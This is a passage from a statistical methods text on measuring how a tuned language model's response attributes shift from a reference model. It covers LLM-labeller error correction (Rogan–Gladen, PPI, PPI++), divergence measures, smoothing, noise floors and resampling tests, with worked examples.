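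Labelling one response at a time gives the attribute shares directly. Bhatia and colleagues did this, giving GPT-4o the question, one response and the topic. Kim and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o both responses, told it which one people had preferred, and asked it to infer which features explained the choice. That suits the study of preference data, but it doesn't measure how often a model's responses have a feature. Anyone who labels pairs should also run each pair in both orders, as *VibeCheck* did, because labellers can favour a response for its position.

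Kim and colleagues also required GPT-4o to pick one of five features in each of five domains. The style features were clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency, and even a pair that differs only in its facts gets one of them. Suppose only 30% of pairs differ in style and the labeller picks clarity for all the others. Clarity will then have a share of at least 70%, and a 20-point change among the pairs that differ will appear as 6 points. A "none of these" option avoids this and keeps the categories exclusive, but it needs a definition too, or the labeller may use it for every difficult case.

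### One label or a probability for each category

A labeller can return a single category or a probability for each category. Bhatia and colleagues used probabilities, converting GPT-4o's log probabilities for the three stances into probabilities that sum to one. If a response's log probabilities are −0.51 for support, −1.20 for neutral and −2.30 for oppose, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If 100 responses all had these probabilities, labelling each with its most likely stance would give a support share of 100%, while averaging the probabilities would give 60%.

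The average is right only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that people label as supportive about 60% of the responses to which the labeller gives a 60% probability of being supportive. Checking this requires human labels. Rescaling can also hide a problem. Raw probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1% would still become 60%, 30% and 10%, although the labeller put 90% of its probability on something else, perhaps the start of a refusal. The total before rescaling is therefore worth recording.

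*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a judge's output probabilities to put an interval around each rating. These intervals can show which responses a person should check, but they don't provide a confidence interval for the share of formal responses.

### How errors change the measured shift

Take human labels as the truth. The labeller's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the chance that it labels a formal response as formal. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the chance that it labels an informal response as informal. If θ is the true share of formal responses, the labeller's share will on average be

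$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Suppose the labeller has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the true share of formal responses is 20% for the reference model and 40% for the tuned model. The measured shares are 0.16 + 0.08 = 24% and 0.32 + 0.06 = 38%. In each sum, the first term counts formal responses that the labeller recognises, and the second counts informal ones that it mistakes for formal. The measured shift is therefore 14 points instead of 20, and the KL divergence of the tuned model's labels from the reference model's is 0.048 nats, less than half the true 0.105.

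When the error rates are the same for both models, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$p_{\text{tuned}}-p_{\text{ref}}=(q_1+q_0-1)\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

The factor *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1 is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect labeller, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.7 here. If the labeller's error rates are the same for both models, its errors shrink the measured shift but can't create one, and they reverse it only if the labeller is worse than guessing.

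If the labeller's error rates differ between the two models' responses, they can create a false shift or hide a real one. Suppose tuning leaves the formal share at 20% but makes informal responses longer and more polished, so the labeller mistakes more of them for formal. If its specificity falls to 0.8 on the tuned model's responses only, the tuned model's measured share is 0.16 + 0.16 = 32%, compared with 24% for the base model, although the true share has not changed. With 1,000 responses from each model, the standard error of this difference is 2 points, so the false shift is four standard errors from zero. Labelling more responses would shrink the standard error without removing the false shift. If instead only sensitivity changed, falling to 0.45 on the tuned model's responses, a true rise from 20% to 40% would be hidden because the measured share would be 24% for both models.

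Hiding the model's name doesn't prevent this, because the labeller's accuracy on tone may depend on a response's length and layout.

### Validation against human labels

To check for unequal errors, you need human labels for responses from both models. You can draw prompts at random and have people label both models' responses to each, without seeing which model wrote a response or how the labeller classified it. It helps to have two people label some of the same responses, because if they often disagree, the definition needs revising. You can then calculate the labeller's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.

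A single agreement figure doesn't show whether the labeller measures the shift correctly. A labeller that calls every response informal agrees with people on 80% of the reference model's responses but finds no shift. Cohen's κ subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so it would be zero for this labeller. But κ still combines false positives and false negatives across both models. Suppose 20% of each model's responses are formal, sensitivity is 0.95 for both, and specificity is 0.98 for the reference model and 0.93 for the tuned model. Agreement is 95% and κ is 0.86, which is conventionally described as almost perfect. Yet the labels show a false 4-point rise, which would be significant in a standard test more than half the time with 1,000 responses per model.

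Arawjo's simulations show the same problem. With yes-or-no labels and a strongly biased judge, about 37% of tests gave false positives even when κ was 0.81, against the intended 5%. On rating scales, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a consistent judge has narrower error bars than a noisy one, so the same bias is more often statistically significant.

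Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition (here, per model) and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. Thirty may be enough for some corrections, but it is too few to compare error rates between models. If 20% of responses are formal, 30 labels per model include about 24 informal responses, and the difference between specificities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a standard error of 10 percentage points. With 200 labels per model, the standard error falls to 4 points. A pooled check of 100 responses, like the one in *Value Drifts*, can reveal a poor labeller but can't show that its error rates are equal across models.

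A labeller that makes no mistakes in a sample of 30 labels could still have an error rate of nearly 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition, with one error in each direction, so that the correction doesn't treat the labeller as flawless.

### Evidence of unequal errors

Recent evidence comes mostly from judgements of correctness or overall preference, not tone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right choice. The answer key gave the correct choice for every question.

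On biology, Mistral Large labelled 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses as correct, but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. The judges disagreed on engineering, where Gemma 3's true lead was 1.2 points. Mistral Large's labels put the lead at 9.3 points. Gemma 4's labels put it at 1.2, but only because they underestimated both models' accuracy by about the same amount.

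*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with users' votes on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini had a specificity of 0.74 on votes between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, meaning that it agreed with 74% of the votes against Claude. Its specificity was 0.44 when Claude's opponent was Qwen3-235B. A newer judge wasn't always better, since GPT-5.2 had a specificity of only 0.47 on the Gemini 2.5 Flash votes. These figures are rough because each comes from fewer than 50 votes.

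Arawjo lists the known biases of language model judges, including preferences for their own outputs and for long or confident responses. Fiedler's data allow a limited check for self-preference, because Gemma 4 was judging Gemma 3, a model from its own family. Its raw labels did not favour Gemma 3, understating its position relative to Qwen on three subjects and placing it accurately on engineering. However, the study wasn't designed to test for self-preference, and judging correctness depends less on taste than judging tone does.

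It is still sensible to choose a labeller from a different family than the models being compared and, for preference tuning, to avoid the model that judged the training comparisons. If that model mistook polish for formality, tuning will have made polished responses more common, and the model will then mislabel them as formal.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If you know the error rates, you can work backwards from the observed share to the true one. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Collecting the terms in θ in the error equation gives *p* = θ(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + 1 − *q*₀, and solving for θ gives

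$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

This is (0.38 + 0.9 − 1)/0.7 = 0.28/0.7 = 40% for the tuned model and 0.14/0.7 = 20% for the reference model. In the false-shift example, using the tuned model's own specificity of 0.8 gives (0.32 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 20%, so the shift disappears.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by *J* magnifies the sampling error in *p*, and the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance as

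$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

where *n* is the number of responses with only machine labels, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers that people labelled informal and formal.

Suppose the labeller classifies 1,000 of the tuned model's responses, and people and the labeller both classify another 200, of which 80 are formal. The uncorrected 38% has a standard error of 1.5 points. The corrected 40% would have a standard error of 2.2 points if the error rates were known exactly. Estimating the error rates raises this to 4.1 points, which gives a 95% interval from 32% to 48%.

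The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points, so adding the 1,000 machine labels and correcting for their errors makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than one from human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, where judging was easier, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

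You can gain precision by assuming that the labeller has the same error rates on both models and pooling the human labels. In the running example, this cuts the standard error of the shift from 5.6 points to 3.1. But if the assumption is wrong, the correction can make the estimated shift less accurate. In the false-shift example, applying the reference model's error rates to both models increases the false shift from 8 points to 11.

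Fiedler tested this by correcting both models with the error rates from Qwen's responses. On biology with Mistral Large, this correction moved the estimated difference from −12.7 points to −33.0 (95% interval −49.3 to −19.4), although the true difference was +4.8. Using separate error rates for each model gave −0.2, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 because *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's responses. On maths, the two models' values of *J* did not differ significantly, but sharing error rates still gave −8.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true difference of +0.3. Finding no significant difference in *J* is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates.

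When an attribute is rare, most of a judge's positive labels can also be wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to identify similar pairs of items from different reviews, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If only 1% of pairs were similar, such a judge would mark about 4% as similar, and nearly four in five of those would be mistakes. When the observed share is below 1 − *q*₀, here 3.2%, the formula gives a negative value, which the researchers set to zero, so a corrected share of zero doesn't mean that the attribute is absent.

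For more than two categories, a confusion matrix *C* replaces the two error rates. Its entry *C_ab* is the chance that the labeller assigns category *a* to a response that belongs in category *b*. The observed shares are *C* times the true shares, so multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of *C* recovers the true ones. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided the extremes of a six-point scale. Of 1,000 items, 250 belonged in the "weak accept" category. The judge put 312 there on average, and the correction reduced this to 265, but the standard error over ten repetitions rose from 2.4 to 11.8 items. Every category needs enough human labels to estimate its column of the matrix, so rare categories may need merging.

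### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need to separate the two kinds of error. It takes the labeller's share on the large set of responses and subtracts the labeller's average error on the human-labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j).$$

Here *m* is the number of human labels, *Y_j* is the human label for response *j* (1 for formal, 0 for informal), and *Ŷ_j* is the machine label. In the false-shift example, the labeller overstates the reference model's share by 4 points and the tuned model's by 12. Subtracting these errors from 24% and 32% gives 20% for both. The machine labels can also be probabilities, and PPI corrects their average even if they are poorly calibrated.

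A refinement called PPI++ gives the machine labels a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}}=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{cal}}),$$

where *Ȳ* is the human-labelled share and *p̂*_cal is the labeller's share on those same responses. If the labeller happens to find more formal responses in the large set than in the human-labelled sample, the sample probably contained too few, and the estimate moves up. With λ at 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ at 0 it uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how well the two sets of labels correlate. It is 0.59 for the tuned model here, and it approaches zero as the labeller approaches guessing, so a poor labeller does little damage.

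The table shows what each method would give on average in the running example, with 1,000 machine labels and 200 human labels per model, assuming all responses are independent.

| Method | Tuned model's share | Standard error (points) | Shift (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, uncorrected | 38% | 1.5 | +14 | 2.0 |
| Human labels only | 40% | 3.5 | +20 | 4.5 |
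| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 40% | 4.1 | +20 | 5.6 |
| PPI | 40% | 3.1 | +20 | 4.1 |
| PPI++ | 40% | 2.6 | +20 | 3.5 |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest standard error, but it is the only biased one. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the PPI correction has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the labeller is perfect. They also prove that for two categories PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

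In their Chatbot Arena test, the human labels were people's votes on a random 10% of comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. However, by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals no wider than about 0.26. The judges seem to have been too inaccurate to make the estimates more precise.

You can predict whether a labeller will help from ρ, the correlation between its labels and people's. With *m* human labels among *N* responses in total, the effective number of human labels is

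$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1-\rho^2\,(1-m/N)}.$$

For the tuned model, ρ² is 0.50, so 200 human labels are worth about 342. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the machine labels below 0.2. These thresholds concern only efficiency, so a high ρ² doesn't make it safe to use the machine labels uncorrected.

PPI requires the human-labelled responses to be a random sample from the same model's output. Correcting the tuned model's estimate with human labels for the reference model would lower it from 38% to 34%, when the correct figure is 40%, even though the labeller has the same error rates on both models. Rogan–Gladen would give the right answer here, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. It is the better choice when the human-labelled set has a different mix of formal and informal responses, provided that the error rates are constant. But anyone measuring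 an attribute shift can draw a random sample from each model's responses, so model-specific PPI++ is usually the better option.

Uneven sampling of responses for human labelling is sometimes useful, for example to find enough cases of a rare attribute. The correction must then weight each labelled response by the inverse of its probability of selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses such weights when earlier results influence which pairs of models people compare next.

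PPI++ can still fail. On Fiedler's biology questions with Mistral Large, it got the sign right but estimated Gemma 3's lead at 14.9 points, when the true lead was 4.8. The 95% interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, narrowly excluded the true value.

### Reporting a corrected shift

The confidence interval should account for sampling error in both the machine-labelled and the human-labelled responses. A bootstrap can do this by redrawing the prompts in each set with replacement, recalculating the error correction and the shift, and repeating this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting shifts. Each time a prompt is drawn, all the responses to it from both models should be included. If the labeller gives different answers when run twice on the same response, as Mistral Large did in Fiedler's study, the bootstrap should redraw those runs too.

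Fiedler and Arawjo both recommend reporting the correction method and the labeller's accuracy for each model. Readers also need to know the labeller's exact version and prompt, how responses were selected for human labelling, and how well the human labellers agreed. For the running example, the main result would read: "The labeller classified 24% of the reference model's responses and 38% of the tuned model's as formal. After PPI++ correction with 200 random human labels per model, the shares were 20% and 40%, a shift of +20 points with a 95% interval from +13 to +27."

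## Computing a divergence between two attribute distributions

A divergence measure reduces the differences between the base and tuned models' corrected shares to one number. When an attribute has more than two categories, the choice of measure can change which of two tuned models appears to have moved further from the base model.

Suppose a labeller sorts responses into five tones, and two tuned models, A and B, started from the same reference model.

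| Tone | Reference | Model A | Change | Model B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.12 | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| Friendly | 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.31 | +0.01 |
| Formal | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.16 | +0.01 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.109 | +0.009 |
| Humorous | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.001 | −0.049 |

Model A has become more neutral, and every other tone has become less common. Model B has hardly changed, except that its humorous responses have almost disappeared.

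### What each measure answers

The signed differences show which tones changed and in which direction, which none of the single-number measures can.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a|P(a)-Q(a)|.$$

Total variation distance (TV) is the smallest share of responses whose tone would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.12 for A and 0.049 for B. The best possible accuracy when guessing from one response's tone which of two equally likely models wrote it is (1 + TV)/2, or 56% for A against the reference and about 52% for B.

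KL divergence, the average log ratio defined at the start, depends on ratios of probabilities instead of differences. Taken for the reference against the tuned model, it measures how surprising the reference model's responses would be if the tuned model had written them. The divergence is 0.031 nats for A and 0.148 for B, so by this measure B looks almost five times as far from the reference model as A. A humorous response is 50 times as likely from the reference model as from B. Humor alone therefore contributes 0.196 nats, and the other four tones bring the total down to 0.148.

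The opposite direction averages over the tuned model's responses, so it is most sensitive to categories that tuning introduced. B is still further from the base model, but only by 0.046 to 0.031, because its humorous responses are so rare that they have little effect on the average.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains it as an amount of information. If you pick one of the two models at random and draw a response from it, the divergence is how much the response's label reduces, on average, your uncertainty about which model you picked. The maximum is log 2, or one bit.

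| Measure | Model A | Model B | Ranked further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.12 | 0.049 | A |
| KL, reference against tuned (nats) | 0.031 | 0.148 | B |
| KL, tuned against reference (nats) | 0.031 | 0.046 | B |
| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | 0.0078 | 0.0156 | B |

Total variation shows how many responses changed tone. KL for the reference against the tuned model shows whether any tone is disappearing, though checking the smallest shares also works. Jensen–Shannon is a reasonable single figure when neither model is the natural starting point. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the base model to the tuned model can't exceed the sum of the distances across the stages in between.

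A reported divergence also needs units. A Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0156 nats is 0.0224 bits, and its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.125 when calculated from nats. Some software, including the Python library SciPy, returns the distance by default.

Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, convert the divergence into a number of responses that is enough to tell two models apart. If all the responses come from one of two equally likely models, the best guess about which model it was will be wrong at most a fraction ε of the time after log(1/ε)/*D* responses, where *D* is the divergence in nats. For an error rate of 5%, 385 responses are enough to tell A from the reference, and 193 are enough for B. The paper also uses an older bound, by which the best guess from a single response is right at least (1 + *d*)/2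 of the time, where *d* is the divergence in bits.

Model B is a counterexample to the paper's second theorem, which is about guessing the source of each response separately and going with the majority. The first four tones are slightly more common in B, so the best guess for any response in those tones is B. But 95% of the reference model's responses also have those tones, so the majority would nearly always attribute them to B. The proof uses an error rate averaged over the two models, although all the responses come from one of them.

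### Empty categories and smoothing

A sample of 1,000 responses from B has a 37% chance of containing no humorous ones. B's measured share would then be zero, making the KL divergence of the reference against B infinite. Because this is always possible, the average over repeated samples is also infinite, which *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) describes as an infinite bias. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) notes that total variation doesn't become infinite when a measured share is zero.

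The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a constant γ to every category's count. With *n_i* responses in category *i*, *n* in total and *k* categories, the smoothed share is

$$\hat p_i=\frac{n_i+\gamma}{n+k\gamma}.$$

The two standard choices are γ = 1, the Laplace estimator, and γ = ½, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator (*Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, 2025). Many programs instead add a tiny constant just to prevent an error.

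Suppose the 1,000 responses from B contain 420 neutral, 310 friendly, 160 formal, 110 enthusiastic and no humorous ones. If we treat the reference shares as known, the result depends on γ as follows.

| γ | KL, reference against B (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.148 |
| ½ | 0.182 |
| 0.01 | 0.377 |
| 0.000001 | 0.838 |
| 0 | Infinite |

Once γ is small, dividing it by ten adds about 0.115 nats to the estimate, which is the missing category's reference share, 0.05, times log 10. The data haven't changed, so this increase comes entirely from the choice of γ. The first row matches the true value only by coincidence, because B would produce one humorous response per thousand on average and γ = 1 adds exactly one. With the same proportions in a sample of 100 responses, γ = 1 would give 0.044 nats.

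A better estimator doesn't solve the problem in general, because every estimator of the KL divergence has an unbounded worst-case error unless the probability ratios are bounded (*Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, 2016). For example, a model that is humorous once in a million responses and one that is humorous once in a billion will produce practically identical samples, but their divergences differ by 0.35 nats.

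The sample does support a lower limit on the KL divergence. Zero humorous responses in 1,000 is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.3%, so if the other tones keep their measured proportions, the divergence is at least about 0.095 nats. It's best to report the count ("0 of 1,000") next to that limit, or to use total variation or Jensen–Shannon, which come to 0.050 and 0.018 with the empty category, close to their true values. Anyone who smooths should use the same constant for both models, state it, and show the result for at least one other value.

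### The noise floor

To calculate the noise floor, take two independent samples of *n* responses each from one model, whose true shares are *p_i*. Call the measured shares *p̂_i* and *q̂_i*, and their difference δ*_i*. When the differences are small, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\sum_i\hat p_i\log\frac{\hat p_i}{\hat q_i}\approx\tfrac12\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{p_i}.$$

The terms proportional to δ*_i* drop out because both sets of shares sum to one. Each measured share has a variance of *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)/*n*, so the average of δ*_i*² is twice that. Substituting,

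$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}]\approx\frac12\sum_i\frac{2p_i(1-p_i)}{n\,p_i}=\frac1n\sum_i(1-p_i)=\frac{k-1}{n}.$$

Each sample contributes half of this, or (*k* − 1)/2*n*. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the same figure for how much a sample understates the entropy (the spread) of its source.

With five categories, the noise floor is 0.04 nats at *n* = 100 and 0.005 at *n* = 805, the number of prompts in AlpacaEval. Model A's true divergence of 0.031 nats is below the noise floor at 100 responses and six times the noise floor at 805. Noise also adds to a real shift, so the measured divergence for A against the reference would average about 0.07 nats at 100 responses and 0.036 at 805.

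An average isn't a cut-off, since noise will exceed it nearly half the time. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, written for monitoring credit-risk models, derive the whole distribution. Between two samples of sizes *n* and *m* from the same source,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\sim\tfrac12\Big(\frac1n+\frac1m\Big)\chi^2_{k-1},\qquad D_{\mathrm{JS}}\sim\tfrac18\Big(\frac1n+\frac1m\Big)\chi^2_{k-1},$$

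where χ² is the chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. They simulated 10,000 pairs of samples with ten categories and 500 observations each, and the average KL divergence was 0.0091, against a predicted 0.0090. For five categories, 95% of same-model comparisons fall below 9.49/*n* nats, which is 0.095 at *n* = 100 and 0.012 at *n* = 805. The Jensen–Shannon values are a quarter of these.

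Total variation also has a noise floor, which falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*n*. For the reference shares here, the floor averages about 0.10 at 100 responses and 0.036 at 805. B's true total variation of 0.049 would be hard to distinguish from noise even with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

These formulas need enough responses in every category. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected responses per category, preferably ten, and at least 400 responses in each sample. With 200 in each, a KL test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate reached up to 7.1%, while the Jensen–Shannon test stayed at about 4.3%. However, the Jensen–Shannon test was less likely to detect a real difference, at 27% against 32% for the KL test. In the tone example, 805 responses from B would contain fewer than one humorous response on average, so the approximation isn't reliable for B.

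The formulas also assume that all the responses are independent, which usually fails when a model answers each prompt several times.

### Bootstrapping by prompt

Five responses to a request for a condolence letter will probably all be formal, so they carry less information than one response to each of five different requests. Redrawing whole prompts in a bootstrap accounts for this, whereas redrawing individual responses would give intervals that are too narrow. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) used 100 prompts with 100 responses to each and redrew the prompts 2,000 times.

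Counting prompts instead of responses as the observations can make the standard error much larger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had rates based on 670 responses to 52 prompts, but the individual judgements were no longer available, so it calculated intervals as if there had been only 52 observations. For a rate of 20%, that raises the standard error from 1.5 to 5.5 points. This is deliberately cautious, and the true standard error depends on how similar the responses to each prompt are.

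A hierarchical bootstrap resamples the prompts, then resamples the responses within each prompt. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), it is more conservative than resampling whole clusters.

Neither version can make up for having very few prompts. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items to test for an effect on harmful compliance. The standard test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18, although 99.5% of the redraws agreed on the direction. In a few redraws, harmful responses had almost no variation, which made the standard errors unstable. The paper reports 0.025 as its main result, but the standard test also relies on approximations that are doubtful with 20 clusters, so the finding is weaker than that value suggests.

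Bootstrap resampling inflates a divergence because it adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. If two models are identical and you have 100 independent responses from each, the measured KL divergence over five categories averages 0.04 nats, and the bootstrap values average about 0.08. KL divergence can't be negative, so the usual percentile interval will exclude zero even though the models don't differ. A divergence interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of a shift. Intervals for the signed differences don't have this problem.

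The bootstrap can also estimate and remove the bias, by doubling the measured divergence and subtracting the bootstrap average. For A against the reference at 100 responses, the measured Jensen–Shannon divergence averages about 0.018 nats and the bootstrap values about 0.028, so the correction gives 0.008, the true value. The correction is harder to apply to KL, because a single redraw with an empty category makes the average infinite.

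### Permutation tests and same-model controls

A permutation test checks whether a divergence as large as the measured one could easily arise if the two models behaved identically. For each prompt, the test pools both models' responses, shuffles them, and splits them into two groups of the original sizes. It then recalculates the divergence from the shuffled groups. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is (k + 1) / 10,001, where k is the number of shuffled divergences at least as large as the measured one. Adding one prevents a p-value of zero.

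The average divergence after shuffling the model labels estimates the noise floor without relying on the chi-square approximation. Shuffling within each prompt preserves the fact that both models answered the same requests. Shuffling across all prompts would mix differences between requests into the noise, and the test would miss real shifts.

According to *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), the same procedure works for any non-negative measure of discrepancy. The measured divergence gives the size of the shift, and the p-value indicates whether noise could explain it, so a report needs both. A large p-value means only that this measure detected no difference in this sample; the models may still differ.

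With enough responses, almost any tuned model will show a statistically significant difference from its reference, so it is often more useful to test whether the shift is large enough to matter. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) set a tolerance for how much behaviour may shift and tested for larger changes as results accumulated. Their test detected changes in behaviour with hundreds of prompts.

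The same-model control, which puts two full-size samples from one model through the whole procedure, is more direct than shuffling. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), a paper on checking which model a paid service is running, describes both approaches. One of its algorithms shuffles the two sets of responses, and the other repeatedly draws both sets from a single model. Although a same-model control can't detect a labeller that makes different errors on the two models, since it samples only one, it can detect faults that shuffling would miss, such as a change in the service's settings between two days of sampling.

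*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) shows how to present the result. It compares the word frequencies of four large text collections and includes the divergence between two halves of each collection in the same table. The smallest divergence between collections is 0.0228 bits, 15 times the largest divergence within a collection, which is 0.0015 bits. The collection with that largest value also has the smallest sample. Its sample is nearly seven times smaller than the others and its divergence is five to eight times larger, roughly as expected if the floor is proportional to 1/*n*.

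### A divergence of 0.147 between US- and UK-tuned models

*Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs*, a blog post about a Stanford study, reports a divergence that needed such a control. The researchers tested whether a model picks up national traits from people's preferences in conversations unrelated to politics. For each of four countries (the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico), they used DPO to tune a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on about 600 preference pairs from PRISM.

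They then gave both models 30 neutral prompts and collected 150 responses from the US model and 140 from the UK model. For each of 22 style features, such as word count and the share of digits, they sorted each model's responses into a 50-bin histogram and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two histograms. The average divergence across the features was 0.147, which the post describes as measurable but modest.

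The noise floor for these samples could be almost as high. If a feature's values were spread evenly over all 50 bins, two samples of these sizes from a single model would have an average divergence of

$$\tfrac18\times49\times\Big(\frac1{150}+\frac1{140}\Big)=0.085\text{ nats},$$

or 0.122 bits. If 0.147 is instead an average of Jensen–Shannon distances, it corresponds to a divergence of roughly 0.02, well below that floor. This calculation is rough, because it assumes independent responses and there are only about three per bin. The real floor may also be lower, since most features probably occupy fewer bins and responses to the same prompt tend to be similar.

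The study's other results also suggest that much of the 0.147 is noise. If the true divergence for the share of digits were 0.219 bits, as reported, someone could identify the model from that feature alone at least 61% of the time. A classifier using all 22 features was right only 52.67% of the time on held-out responses, ranging from 45.83% to 60.83% across five test groups. The classifier was linear, though, so it may have missed some differences in the shape of the histograms.

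The post calls 52.67% a statistically significant improvement on guessing, but with 290 responses the standard error is 2.9 points. The group accuracies are multiples of 1/120, which suggests that the classifier was run on 600 responses. Even then, the standard error would be 2 points and the result would be within sampling error.

For three of the 22 features, the bootstrap interval for the difference in means excluded zero. The US model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the UK model used more question marks. If the features were independent, three or more such results would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so these differences may be real but the evidence is weak.

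The simplest control would be to shuffle the existing responses within each prompt and recalculate the average over the 22 features, with the same bins. The UK model is ten responses short of five per prompt, so the comparison should exclude any prompt that only one model answered. A same-model control would collect another 150 responses from the US model and compare them with the first 150. Using ten bins instead of 50 would lower the noise floor to about 0.016 nats.

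Neither control would show that nationality caused a difference, because two models tuned on different sets of 600 pairs may diverge whoever supplied the preferences. To test for this, you could pool the US and UK pairs, split them at random into two sets, tune a model on each, and measure the divergence between the two models. You could repeat this several times and check whether the US–UK divergence is larger than those from the random splits. The comparison is also between two tuned models, so measuring how far either one moved from the original Qwen model would require responses from that model too.

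The researchers also tested whether each model's answers to survey questions matched opinion in its own country better than opinion elsewhere. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was +0.022 for the US model, +0.021 for the UK, −0.033 for Chile and −0.016 for Mexico. All four intervals included zero, so the researchers report no reliable transfer of opinions.

### Where sampling noise gathers

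In the derivation of the noise floor, each category contributes (1 − *p_i*)/*n*, so a rare category adds slightly more noise than a common one. In the tone example, enthusiastic and humorous responses make up 15% of the reference model's output but account for 46% of the noise.

This is more pronounced when the rare categories are measured separately. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked language models to write out the probability that a given traveller would choose each of 300 US airports, and repeated each request up to 20 times. They split each distribution into its mode (the five most probable airports) and its tail (all the others), rescaled each part to sum to one, and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between repeated answers from the same model.

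After the first few repetitions, the divergence was about 0.06 nats in the mode and 0.12 to 0.13 in the tail, which held 37% to 40% of the probability. When the researchers counted the top 15 airports as the mode, the tail held only 4% to 6% and its divergence rose to between 0.23 and 0.29. They note that rescaling causes part of this increase, because small absolute fluctuations become large relative ones.

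Each answer was a complete list of probabilities, so these figures aren't noise floors for counted labels. When the researchers instead asked for a single destination 300 times at the same low temperature, Llama 3.3 70B chose Chicago O'Hare every time. The pattern should still hold for counted labels, because a tail with a share *w* of the responses provides only *wn* responses for estimating the shares within it. If the tail has *k_t* categories, its KL noise floor is about (*k_t* − 1)/*wn*.

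The next table splits the tone example this way, with neutral and friendly tones as the mode and 805 responses per model. It gives the KL divergence of the reference against the tuned model, in nats, after rescaling each part.

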